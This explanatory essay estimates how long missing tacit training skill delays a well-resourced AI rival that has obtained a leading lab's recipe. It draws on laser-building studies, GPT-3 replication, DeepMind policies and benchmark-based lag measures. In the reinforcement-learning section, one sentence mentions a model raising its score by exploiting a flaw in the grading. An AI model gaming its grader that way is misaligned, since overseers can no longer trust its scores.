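# How long unwritten training skill delays a well-resourced AI rival

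## What the delay is and which skills cause it

Tacit skill in AI training is know-how that engineers at a leading lab have not written down. They learned it by training models or by working beside people who had. The recipe is the written part of the method: the code, settings, data mixture, schedules and notes behind a model. A rival that obtains the recipe still lacks the tacit skill, and the tacit delay is the extra time it takes to make up for that lack. Nobody has measured this delay directly.

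Suppose a company has copied a leading lab's training code and notes, everything except the finished model. It has enough chips, similar data and good engineers, but none of them has trained a model of this size in this way. Eleven days into the run, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, jumps. According to the notes, the leader saw two such jumps, ignored the first and rewound the run after the second. The notes don't include how anyone knew to treat them differently. If the company guesses wrong, it either wastes a week of computing or ends up with a damaged model and doesn't find out until much later.

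This company is a well-resourced rival, meaning it has money, chips, data and able engineers, and lacks only the leader's particular training experience. The restriction matters because a rival without chips would be delayed by that shortage whatever it knew. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, makes the same point about theft, that a stolen recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. The study also warns that some of the most valuable ideas in AI are compact enough to leak in a phone call. Such an idea may be unwritten, but it is more a secret than a skill, and it delays a rival only until someone reveals it.

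### Knowledge that instructions leave out

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that people can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance. Similarly, a medical student can learn the symptoms of every disease from a textbook but still has to learn at the bedside how to recognise one. Codified knowledge is the kind recorded in textbooks, manuals and databases, such as rules and procedures. The two kinds depend on each other. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out that people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret codified instructions and fit them to a real case.

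Polanyi thought the boundary between what a teacher can and can't describe could move. Motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and a teacher can then describe them. But the pupil still has to discover how to put the movements together, which the teacher can't put into words. Able engineers with a stolen recipe have to make the same kind of discovery without a teacher.

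The best-known evidence that unwritten skill causes real delay comes from the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to by the summer of 1971. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Two of his respondents had tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and both failed.

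One missing detail was the length of a wire. As Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), a person working from the circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser would not fire. People who had seen a working laser built a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

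A source laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. Meanwhile, another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the first group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. He also estimated that this type of laser might take several weeks to build, and that anyone who had built the simpler type before could build another in a few days. Most of the six months was therefore spent trying to follow an instruction that an experienced builder would have known to ignore.

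The comparison with AI needs care, partly because several of the laser builders held details back on purpose, and stealing a lab's working files would get around much of that. Collins also thought his case probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and few scientists had learned its tricks as apprentices. Scientists could also learn to build a laser without contact with the inventors. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced type.

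A later study helps show which kinds of missing knowledge a theft would supply. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals died away far more slowly than any Western laboratory could measure. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributed only part of those 20 years to missing tacit knowledge. Western scientists also doubted the result or suspected that the Russians had special crystals. Once a Glasgow group took the result seriously, the transfer took about a year. It began with a week's visit to Moscow in the summer of 1998, followed by a week with a Moscow physicist in Glasgow and months of failure. Another week together in June 1999 produced the result. By September, a member of the group had repeated it at Stanford without a Russian present.

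Collins used the case to separate five kinds of knowledge that pass between people who work together:

- things the expert conceals, or has no room to publish;
- things the expert does not think to mention and the learner does not think to ask;
- things that someone can show but not describe, such as how much grease to put on a thread;
- things the expert does without realising that they matter;
- things people do without knowing how, such as speaking grammatically.

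Stolen files contain most of the first kind, but they contain the others only where a log or code comment happens to preserve a trace. The Glasgow physicists said they had mainly learned patience, because they had been accepting a reading after a morning's work while their visitor would keep adjusting for days. Collins therefore suggested that scientists publish how many attempts a result had taken. By the same reasoning, a lab's complete record of failed runs might save a thief more time than the clean final version of its code.

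### The stages of training and the skill each one needs

Developers train a frontier model in stages. They prepare the data, pretrain the model on it, improve the model with reinforcement learning, and evaluate the result, though in practice they evaluate the model throughout.

**Data preparation** means collecting text, filtering it, removing duplicates and deciding the proportions. Much of this is easy to write down. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model with 550 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), describes 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in two mixtures, one of 15 trillion chosen for variety and then one of 5 trillion chosen for quality. The ability to recognise a data fault from its symptoms tends to stay unwritten. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on the Mellum 2 language model, traces two early jumps in the loss to passages with almost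 no variety, such as a single repeated token. A fainter pattern, 16 regular dips in each phase of training, came from duplicates that sat at the same place in each of 16 blocks of data. Another odd shift, after a move to a different cluster of machines, was an artefact of how the software calculated one of its measures. These explanations are simple, but finding them required knowing where to look and recognising when there was nothing to fix.

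**Pretraining** is the long stage in which the model learns to predict text, and its typical unwritten skill is diagnosing a spike, or sudden rise in loss. Some spikes are harmless. In *BioMatrix* (2026), a report on a model of biological data, the developers compared saved versions of the model from before and after each prominent spike and found no meaningful damage. Other spikes call for a restart or a return to an earlier saved version, as on some of the runs in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Experience with an earlier model is an imperfect guide, because the great majority of spikes in the older K2-V2 came in the first 40% of training, but only 52% did in the most similar newer model. Theory does not fully solve the problem either. According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), the usual remedies can make training steadier without revealing the cause, and some spikes appear only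 after very long training, so a short trial run would miss them.

NVIDIA's run is the closest example in this literature of a team following a complete recipe with ample chips. Its engineers reused the recipe for a smaller NVIDIA model, with a few adjustments, and the training still diverged. One possible cause was the low-precision number format they used to save computing, but when they switched to a more precise format partway through, the loss went wrong in much the same way. The case is evidence that a recipe can fail at a new scale, even for the people who wrote it. It is weaker evidence about theft, since a thief who repeats a run at its original size has an easier job than NVIDIA had. It also shows that experienced teams get stuck, so a rival's troubles are not all due to inexperience.

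Pretraining also requires someone to keep thousands of chips busy. *Mycroft* (2025) cites Meta's count of 419 interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3, nearly eight a day, and describes faults that stop a run without setting off any alarm. Engineers once relied on experience to find the faulty machine, but they have since automated much of that work. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), automatic inspection detects most of the listed hardware faults within a minute, compared with about ten minutes without it. The tool in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) completes its analysis in under five seconds, even for jobs on 32,000 chips or more. A rival that copies the codebase also gets such tools, although it may have to adapt them to its own chips and network.

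Before a large training run, developers test their choices on small runs and have to judge which results will hold at scale. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company trained a small model on 11 trillion tokens, describes promising small tests that failed to carry over and a run that the team restarted after 1 trillion tokens. It calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" in which teams that train a model every quarter improve much faster than teams that train one a year. This judgment matters less to a rival that only wants to repeat a finished recipe, because the leader has already made the choices. It matters again when the rival has to change the recipe to suit its own chips or data, or wants to go beyond it.

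In **reinforcement learning**, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. NVIDIA trained its model on a wide mix of reasoning, coding, safety and chat tasks, trained more than ten specialist models alongside it, and then merged their abilities into one model. It published the recipes and the task environments, but a list of environments is little help in noticing when a score is rising because the model has found a flaw in the grading. People learn to spot that by reading many of the model's attempts.

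**Evaluation** depends on knowing which measurements to trust. Hugging Face warns that a noisy measure can lead a team to act on differences that aren't real. Even the last step of NVIDIA's pretraining required judgment. The engineers built many candidate models by averaging saved versions in different ways, then picked one with a good balance of knowledge, mathematics and code. The report gives the choice and the reason, but how much mathematics the engineers would have given up for a little more knowledge is harder to write down.

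All of these skills are increasingly being written down, some faster than others. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes three recurring kinds of instability and the monitoring built to catch them early, and reports only one isolated loss spike in the whole run. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which originally took a very large team. That estimate is strong evidence that older skills quickly become routine, but weaker evidence about the newest methods.

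AI might shorten the delay, but the evidence so far is mixed. In the experiments in *PRAXIS* (2026), AI coding agents struggled to learn a project's unwritten conventions by reading its code. In one case, an agent confidently submitted well-formed work that failed every test. But *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can work out the rules behind experts' decisions and write them up as steps for novices. That method needs a record of the decisions, which is another reason a lab's logs may be worth more to a thief than its code.

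### Absorption time, tacit delay and rediscovery time

Three lengths of time are easy to confuse. Absorption time runs from the day the rival obtains the code and recipe to the day it matches the capability that they produced. Tacit delay is the part of absorption time that an experienced team with the same chips and data would not have needed. Rediscovery time is how long the rival would take to reach the same capability with no access to the leader's code or recipe. In symbols:

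tacit delay = absorption time − experienced team's time

time saved by the recipe = rediscovery time − absorption time

The timeline below uses invented numbers, counted in months from the day the rival obtains the recipe.

| | Preparation | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning and final evaluation | Matches the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced team with the recipe | 0 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 4 to 6 | month 6 |
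| Rival with the recipe | 0 to 2 | 2 to 7, including an abandoned run | 7 to 10 | month 10 |
| Rival without the recipe | 0 to 10 | 10 to 15 | 15 to 18 | month 18 |

Absorption time here is ten months and rediscovery time is eighteen, so the recipe saved the rival eight months. The tacit delay is four months, with one in preparation, two in pretraining and one at the end. In every row, the rival finishes when it reaches the capability that the recipe produced, and the leader will have moved on by then. This is one reason published gaps between labs, which also reflect differences in chips and data, cannot replace any of these figures.

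The experienced team also spends three months on pretraining, so the length of a run is not part of the tacit delay. The computing the recipe requires and the number and speed of the chips set a minimum time that skill cannot reduce. Attributing all ten months to missing skill would overstate the delay it causes by a factor of two and a half. The comparison also has to use the rival's own chips throughout. If they are slower than the leader's, both of the top rows get longer, and the extra months are due to hardware.

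Abandoned runs are harder to classify. The two months that the rival lost in the example count as tacit delay only on the assumption that the experienced team would not have lost them. But experienced teams also lose time, as Hugging Face did when it restarted its run, so the estimate for the experienced team should include its usual share of mishaps. Leaving them out overstates the tacit delay.

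The length of a training run affects the tacit delay indirectly. A mistake that shows up within an hour sets a team back about an hour, while one that shows up only near the end of a three-month run can set it back most of three months, and an inexperienced team will make more of these late-appearing mistakes. With more chips, the run is shorter and less time is lost to each one, so two rivals with the same gap in experience can have quite different tacit delays.

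## Published and implied estimates, and what each one measures

Published figures for how long AI rivals take to catch up range from about two months to about two years. Much of the spread comes from measuring from different events, such as a lab publishing a paper, an employee resigning, or spies copying a finished model. Nobody has measured from the day a well-resourced rival obtained a working recipe, so every figure needs some correction before it can be used to estimate the delay caused by unwritten skill.

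### How long rivals took to match GPT-3

The most detailed study is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities. It uses nine case studies, running to November 2022, to trace how models similar to GPT-3 spread to other organisations. GPT-3 is a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. The models are now obsolete, but Cottier estimated the dates, costs and team sizes of whole projects, so readers can see how the time was spent.

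DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful copy of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper, in May 2022. A model counted as a copy if its developers trained it from scratch with the same architecture and it scored within 2% of GPT-3 on the same benchmarks. Cottier knew of only one other deliberate attempt, by the independent research collective EleutherAI, and it had not succeeded.

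DeepMind took seven months to beat GPT-3, a third of the time it took to copy GPT-3, but its team was already experienced. Cottier judges that DeepMind had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, and that it hadn't done so because it didn't realise how useful one would be or how predictably larger models improved. It had also begun to scale up its language models before the GPT-3 paper appeared. Its seven months are therefore closer to the time an experienced team needs than to the delay an inexperienced one would face.

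The 23 months between the GPT-3 paper and Meta's publication look more like the delay in question, since Meta set out to reproduce a known result. The work took about 78 days, including 33 for the training run, and Meta published four months after training ended. Counting back from publication, Meta started about 16 months after the GPT-3 paper and had its copy after about 19. Missing skill can't have delayed the team by more than 78 days once it started. Cottier thinks the difficulty of finding skilled people and the cost of compute did the most to slow the spread of these models, so a shortage of skilled people may also have been one reason Meta started late.

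Waiting also made Meta's job easier. Cottier estimates that the computing for the final training run cost OpenAI $12 million and Meta $1.7 million. Newer chips account for part of the difference. By the time Meta began, other developers had also published insights and open-source software that covered some of what OpenAI's engineers had to work out for themselves in 2020. But Meta's job was harder than a thief's, because OpenAI had published its paper but not its training software. The 78 days therefore fall somewhere between an absorption time and a rediscovery time.

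Cottier ranks access to compute as the main barrier to building a model like GPT-3, with machine learning and engineering expertise second. Total computing costs were about 16 times labour costs (90% interval 3 to 81), although the labour figure covers only salaries, not the cost of finding good enough people. The ranking covers every organisation that might have wanted such a model, and many of them had too few chips. A well-resourced rival has enough compute by definition, so expertise may be the next barrier it faces.

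The study's closest measure of tacit skill is Cottier's estimate that the core team needed at least two years of collective experience in training and debugging models with billions of parameters. This is the whole team's experience added together, so four people with six months each would qualify, and it does not imply a two-year delay. A rival can also hire such people, in which case the delay depends on how long recruitment takes.

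The requirement also depends on money. Cottier estimates that four people with two years' experience between them would have been enough with a computing budget of about $10 million, but that with $2 million, a developer would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had. The larger budget pays for failed attempts and inefficient training. A rich rival can therefore make up for some of its inexperience by spending more, though failed attempts also take time unless it has enough chips to run several at once.

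Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had published nothing, it would have been about six months (90% interval 1 to 18) before another developer either built a model as capable as GPT-3 or discovered the scaling laws behind it. Those laws predict how much a model improves with more data, computing and parameters. The estimate is close to a rediscovery time, but probably shorter than any particular rival's would have been, because it covers only the time until the first developer succeeded, and that developer might have discovered the scaling laws without yet building the model.

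### Inside information and stolen models

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a much shorter figure in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), a post written with a colleague. Shlegeris guesses that working at a leading lab, with access to its private information, would be as useful for learning more as seeing now what Shlegeris will know as an outsider in 2.5 months. The lab employees Shlegeris asked gave a similar median answer.

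The comparison covers information that would help make AI go well, so it is a limited measure of training skill. Shlegeris puts the most weight on how labs train models to be safe and handle problems, and the least on algorithms and architecture. A company building a competing model would reverse that order. Shlegeris also talks to lab researchers all the time and hears their rumours, so a less well-connected outsider would gain more from the job. For both reasons, 2.5 months may be too low for a commercial rival.

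Papers and gossip from the future also wouldn't supply any tacit skill, and the estimate explicitly leaves out the other advantages of working at a lab. If the estimate belongs in the previous section's sums, it is part of the time saved by the recipe, not the tacit delay.

The reasoning behind the guess is more relevant than the number. Shlegeris doubts that leading labs have much "secret sauce", because models that anyone can download are not far behind closed ones despite being trained with less compute and worse data. If this is right, neither the recipe nor the skill of using it can delay a rival for very long. But the post also notes that developers probably trained many of the open models partly on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). A lab that does this can come close to the leader's capability while remaining further behind in method.

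Some secrets have lasted longer than 2.5 months. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Shlegeris thinks competition has since made such long delays harder to sustain, but expects them to return if one company pulls well ahead.

The best-known figures for a rival's lag before and after a theft come from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a carefully researched work of fiction. It follows an American leader, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, both invented. Other American companies start out three to nine months behind OpenBrain. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind. Chinese agents steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, and by August China is two months behind.

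The four-month improvement came from spies stealing the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the finished model. DeepCent could run that model without repeating the training, and so without most of the skill that training requires. A rival with only a stolen recipe would still need that skill, so the improvement does not measure the value of a stolen recipe.

The six-month gap before the theft is the more relevant figure. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence has been collecting OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years and occasionally stealing its code, so DeepCent already has part of the recipe and is still half a year behind. But DeepCent is also short of chips, which the scenario presents as its main limit. All of China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, much of it on older or smuggled hardware. A rival with as many chips as OpenBrain would presumably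 be less than six months behind, but there is no way to work out how much less.

Differences in chip supply also make the two-month gap harder to interpret. The gap measures how long ago OpenBrain was at DeepCent's current level. DeepCent is advancing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of compute, so it would need roughly four months to reach OpenBrain's current level.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, uses the same six-month lag. It also estimates that about 1,000 employees of a leading American lab have broad access to its algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. Like the ideas that can leak in a phone call, these insights are secrets rather than tacit skill.

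All of these lags are assumptions informed by trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They are guesses about how far behind a rival might be, and they don't provide evidence about why it would be behind.

### What DeepMind's precautions imply

The precautions companies take to protect their knowledge are also some evidence of its value. In 2025, journalists reported on two such precautions at Google DeepMind, each with a definite length.

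According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, DeepMind's non-compete clauses kept former staff from working for rival companies for periods such as six months, and some senior researchers had to spend a full year on paid leave. These periods began when the employee quit. If DeepMind was willing to pay people not to work for up to a year, it presumably thought their knowledge would be useful to a competitor for about that long.

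Their knowledge included both secrets and skill, but the secrets probably explain the length of six to twelve months better. Someone who can diagnose a failing training run will still be able to do it a year later, while a list of which experiments worked goes out of date much sooner. On this reading, six to twelve months is an estimate of how long a secret keeps its value before others rediscover it or something better replaces it.

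There are other reasons to have a non-compete. Having to wait a year before joining a rival discourages employees from leaving and rivals from making offers. One former employee asked Business Insider, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" The clause also deprives a competitor of a good engineer, whatever that engineer knows. DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, where courts will enforce a non-compete they consider reasonable, but California refuses to enforce nearly all of them, so a Californian lab whose staff can move straight to a rival may value its secrets just as highly.

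Non-competes can delay the movement of skilled people to rivals, but they don't stop it. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Zeki, a company that tracks technical talent, on researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months. A quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least three in five joined a direct competitor.

DeepMind's other precaution was to hold back research papers. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* puts the embargo at "up to" six months and adds that DeepMind blocked some papers completely. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the claims to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. All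 three accounts rely on the same Financial Times story, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The length of an embargo is an even less direct measure of tacit skill than the length of a non-compete. An embargo protects things that researchers have already written down, and a thief with access to the lab's files could read the paper on the day of the theft. It also starts only when the paper would otherwise have been published, by which time the result may be months old. A company has little competitive reason to keep withholding a paper once its rivals have worked out the same thing, so the policy might reflect a belief that a typical result stays exclusive for around six months. That matches Cottier's estimate for GPT-3, but an administrator might also choose six months because it is a round number, so the match may be a coincidence.

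Labs have also held back papers for reputation and safety, not only for competition. ITdaily reports that the papers DeepMind blocked included some that made its Gemini models look bad beside competitors. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, in both cases apparently in part to delay wide access to a powerful model.

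The embargo held back DeepMind's papers for a few more months, but it may also have led some of the people with unwritten knowledge to leave. Fortune reports that DeepMind now hires about two people in these technical roles for each one who leaves, down from roughly 12. Zeki's researchers suggest that stricter publication rules made the lab less attractive to people who care about research. The timing fits, but higher pay elsewhere could have had the same effect.

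### Valuable secrets and experienced teams

AI company leaders appear to disagree about what a competitor would most want to take. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Absorbing such a secret takes little skill, so an able engineer who finds the right lines can use them quickly, though recognising them might take experience. Amodei was asking for government help against industrial espionage at the time, so he had a reason to stress how much a thief could gain.

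Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, argued in a July 2024 interview that secrecy protects a lab only temporarily and that its lasting advantage is a team with accumulated know-how (translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*). In another translation, quoted by Fortune (2025), he calls the team's growth "our real moat". He expressed a similar view in July 2026, telling investors that DeepSeek consists of ordinary people who work well together, according to leaked minutes described in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Liang has an incentive to take this view, because DeepSeek gives its models away and he has to explain to investors and recruits what advantage the company keeps.

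Amodei and Liang can both be right, because Amodei was talking about the loss of a discovery a lab has already made, and Liang about the ability to make the next one. A rival that copies the few lines of code gets the benefit of that discovery but still has to find the next one itself. Much of the know-how Liang values would therefore matter only after the tacit delay is over.

Liang's own company is also a reason to doubt that such know-how takes many years to build. In ChinaTalk's translation, he describes the developers of DeepSeek V2 as mostly new graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university, none of whom had returned from abroad. One young researcher thought of a new design for attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate different parts of a text, which cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. A dedicated team then spent months getting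 it to work. Those months included invention as well as engineering, so a rival with the finished design should need less time.

Neither man said how long an advantage lasts, but other remarks of theirs allow a rough calculation. Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Half of this gap, a factor of two, came from model structure and the way training proceeds, and the other factor of two came from less efficient use of data. Amodei said that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. An efficiency gap can then be turned into time:

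months behind = 12 × log(efficiency gap) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

A fourfold efficiency gap equals 12 months of progress if efficiency improves fourfold a year. That is the lower end of the "one or two years" that Liang said people often quoted for China's lag. If efficiency improves eightfold a year, the same gap equals eight months. Both figures include the effects of secrets and better data as well as skill, and the labs in question did not have the leaders' recipes. The part due to tacit skill must therefore be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

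The same formula can convert the value of Amodei's secrets into time. He did not explain what the $100 million measured. If it is the saving on a training run that would otherwise cost $1 billion, the run needs 10% less computing, and at fourfold yearly improvement the secret is worth about four weeks. Ten such secrets, each cutting the remaining cost by 10%, would be worth about nine months. Small secrets that a thief could copy could therefore account for most of a lab's lead, and skill for only a modest part.

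None of the figures below measures tacit skill alone. Meta's 78 days come closest because they include any time the team lost to inexperience, but they also include time spent on work any team would have had to do.

| Estimate | Figure | Method | Clock starts | Does it isolate tacit skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better model than GPT-3 (Rethink Priorities) | 7 months | Case study | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | No. DeepMind already had the expertise |
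| A successful copy of GPT-3 (Rethink Priorities) | 23 months, including a 78-day project | Case study | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | No. Most of the time passed before the project began |
| Experience needed to build a GPT-3-like model (Rethink Priorities) | 2 years, shared among the team | Judgement from case studies | No clock | Partly, but it is an amount of experience and not a delay |
| Independent discovery without publication (Rethink Priorities) | 6 months (90% interval 1 to 18) | Judgement | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | No. It is closer to rediscovery time |
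| Value of inside information (Shlegeris) | 2.5 months | Personal guess | The present, as of May 2026 | No. It covers information useful for safety |
| American rivals' lag (*AI 2027*) | 3 to 9 months | Scenario assumption | When the leader had the same capability | No |
| China's lag before the theft (*AI 2027*) | About 6 months, mid-2026 | Scenario assumption | When the leader had the same capability | No. China is short of chips |
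| China's lag after the theft (*AI 2027*) | 2 months, August 2027 | Scenario assumption | When the leader had the same capability | No. China stole the finished model |
| DeepMind non-competes (TechRepublic) | 6 to 12 months | Implied by company policy | The employee's departure | No. They cover secrets and skill, and deter resignations |
| DeepMind embargoes (ITdaily) | Up to 6 months | Implied by company policy | When the paper would have come out | No. They cover only written knowledge |
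| Delays to the GPT-3 and Gopher papers (Rethink Priorities) | 4 and 9 months | Estimate from case studies | When each paper could have been ready | No. Safety was part of the motive |
| China's efficiency gap (ChinaTalk, Council on Foreign Relations) | About 12 months | Calculated from Liang's and Amodei's remarks | When the leaders had the same efficiency, as of July 2024 | No. It includes secrets and data |

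## Measuring how far behind rivals are

Researchers usually estimate how far one AI developer is behind another by comparing their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. They take a model the rival released, find the leader's model that scored about the same, and count the months between the two release dates. Most estimates for 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones.

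These lags are the only part of the problem that is measured regularly, but they don't isolate the delay caused by unwritten skill, because they also include the effects of chips, data and distillation. They aren't a reliable upper limit on that delay either, because a rival that trains on the leader's outputs might catch up on benchmarks sooner than it could learn to use the leader's recipe.

### From test scores to a capability score

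A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare models over longer periods. The calculation has three steps.

1. Epoch collects benchmark scores from its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. A model needs at least four scores to enter the index.
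2. A statistical model assigns each AI model one capability score and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50%, and the slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. The software adjusts all these numbers together until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible.
3. Epoch sets the scale by fixing two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

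The predicted score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 88%, and one at 170 should score 98%. Another ten points of capability would add less than two percentage points, so the benchmark could no longer separate the strongest models. At that level, the index relies more on harder benchmarks. It can also compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results connect those benchmarks.

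The index's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete. In a separate analysis, Epoch found that the best available score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or a little over one point a month.

### From capability scores to months

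The Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Its score in Epoch's table is 157.33, which falls between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (156.22, released 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55, released 5 March). Kimi K3 was therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind at release. Interpolating linearly between the two American models gives a lag of about 4.9 months.

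The scores are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.74 to 159.70. Looking up both ends in the same table gives a lag of roughly four to seven months, and that range treats the American scores as exact. The scores also change as results come in. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gave Kimi K3 a preliminary score of 155.53 within days of its release, nearly two points below Epoch's later figure.

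Epoch's published averages cover every day of the period, not only release days. For each day, Epoch takes the rival's best model and works out how long ago the leader was at that level, then averages the results. A rival that releases nothing for two months falls two months further behind on this measure. The average therefore tends to be longer than a lag measured on a release day, when the rival is closest to the leader.

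Epoch AI used this method and found that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones from 2023 to December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged closed models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and late May 2026.

The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. In the 2026 analysis, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag would have been six months instead of four. The analysis of Chinese models instead counted scores within one point of each other as equal. Open models and Chinese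 models are also different groups, since some of the best open models in 2023 and 2024 were American, such as Meta's Llama. The seven-month and three-month lags are therefore hard to compare, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

A month of lag also represents more capability than it used to. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched the original GPT-4. On Epoch's later scores, the best Chinese model that month, DeepSeek-V2, was about four points below the best American one. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was about five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The lag had fallen from 14 months to about five, but the gap in points had, if anything, grown slightly. American models had improved slowly in the year after GPT-4 and much faster since. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, also observes that "the months are denser now", and its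 median guess for the lag was six months.

In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave the newest published figure, reporting that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That would undo a little under half of the narrowing of the gap since May 2024.

### Looking back and looking forward

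All the measured figures so far are observed lags: how long ago the leader had the capability that the rival has now. A forward lag is how long the rival will need to reach the capability that the leader has now. If both sides improve steadily, the same distance in points produces both figures:

observed lag = points behind ÷ leader's past gain per month

forward lag = points behind ÷ rival's future gain per month

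Suppose a rival is six points behind the leader. If the leader has been gaining 1.2 points a month, the observed lag is five months. If the rival gains only 0.8 points a month from now on, the forward lag is seven and a half months. The two lags are equal only when the rival's future pace matches the leader's past pace. This is why DeepCent's two-month lag in *AI 2027* meant about four months of work.

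For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated an observed lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, the same range as above. The forward estimates, for matching Anthropic's Mythos Preview, were much longer. That model launched on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 put it at about 161 points by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index. If Moonshot continued on its past trend, it would reach that level on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after launch. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), another Chinese company, would get there about a week later. The trend for China's best models as a group was slower and would reach 161 points in March 2027, 11 months after launch (90% interval: 8.7 to 14.4 months).

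These figures overstate the difference between the observed and forward lags because they count from different dates. The observed lag ends on 16 July, when Kimi K3 came out, but the forward estimates start in April, more than three months earlier. Counted from 16 July, Moonshot's forward lag was 5.3 months and China's was 7.7. Moonshot's forward lag is close to its observed lag, as expected from the formula, because scaling01 found Moonshot improving by 13.8 points a year, while the American frontier was improving by about 14.

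A leader can make a large jump without changing the observed lag until the rival releases its next model, whereas the forward lag changes immediately. Kimi K3, for example, was level with models from February and March, so its observed lag would have been the same if Mythos Preview had never existed.

The forward lag is also more useful for estimating the effects of theft. Counted from the day the leader reached a capability, it is a rough forecast of rediscovery time, or how long the rival would take without the recipe. It is rough because the rival may meanwhile be learning from published research and the leader's outputs, and because a straight line through past scores can't predict the next change in method.

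### How the choice of test changes the answer

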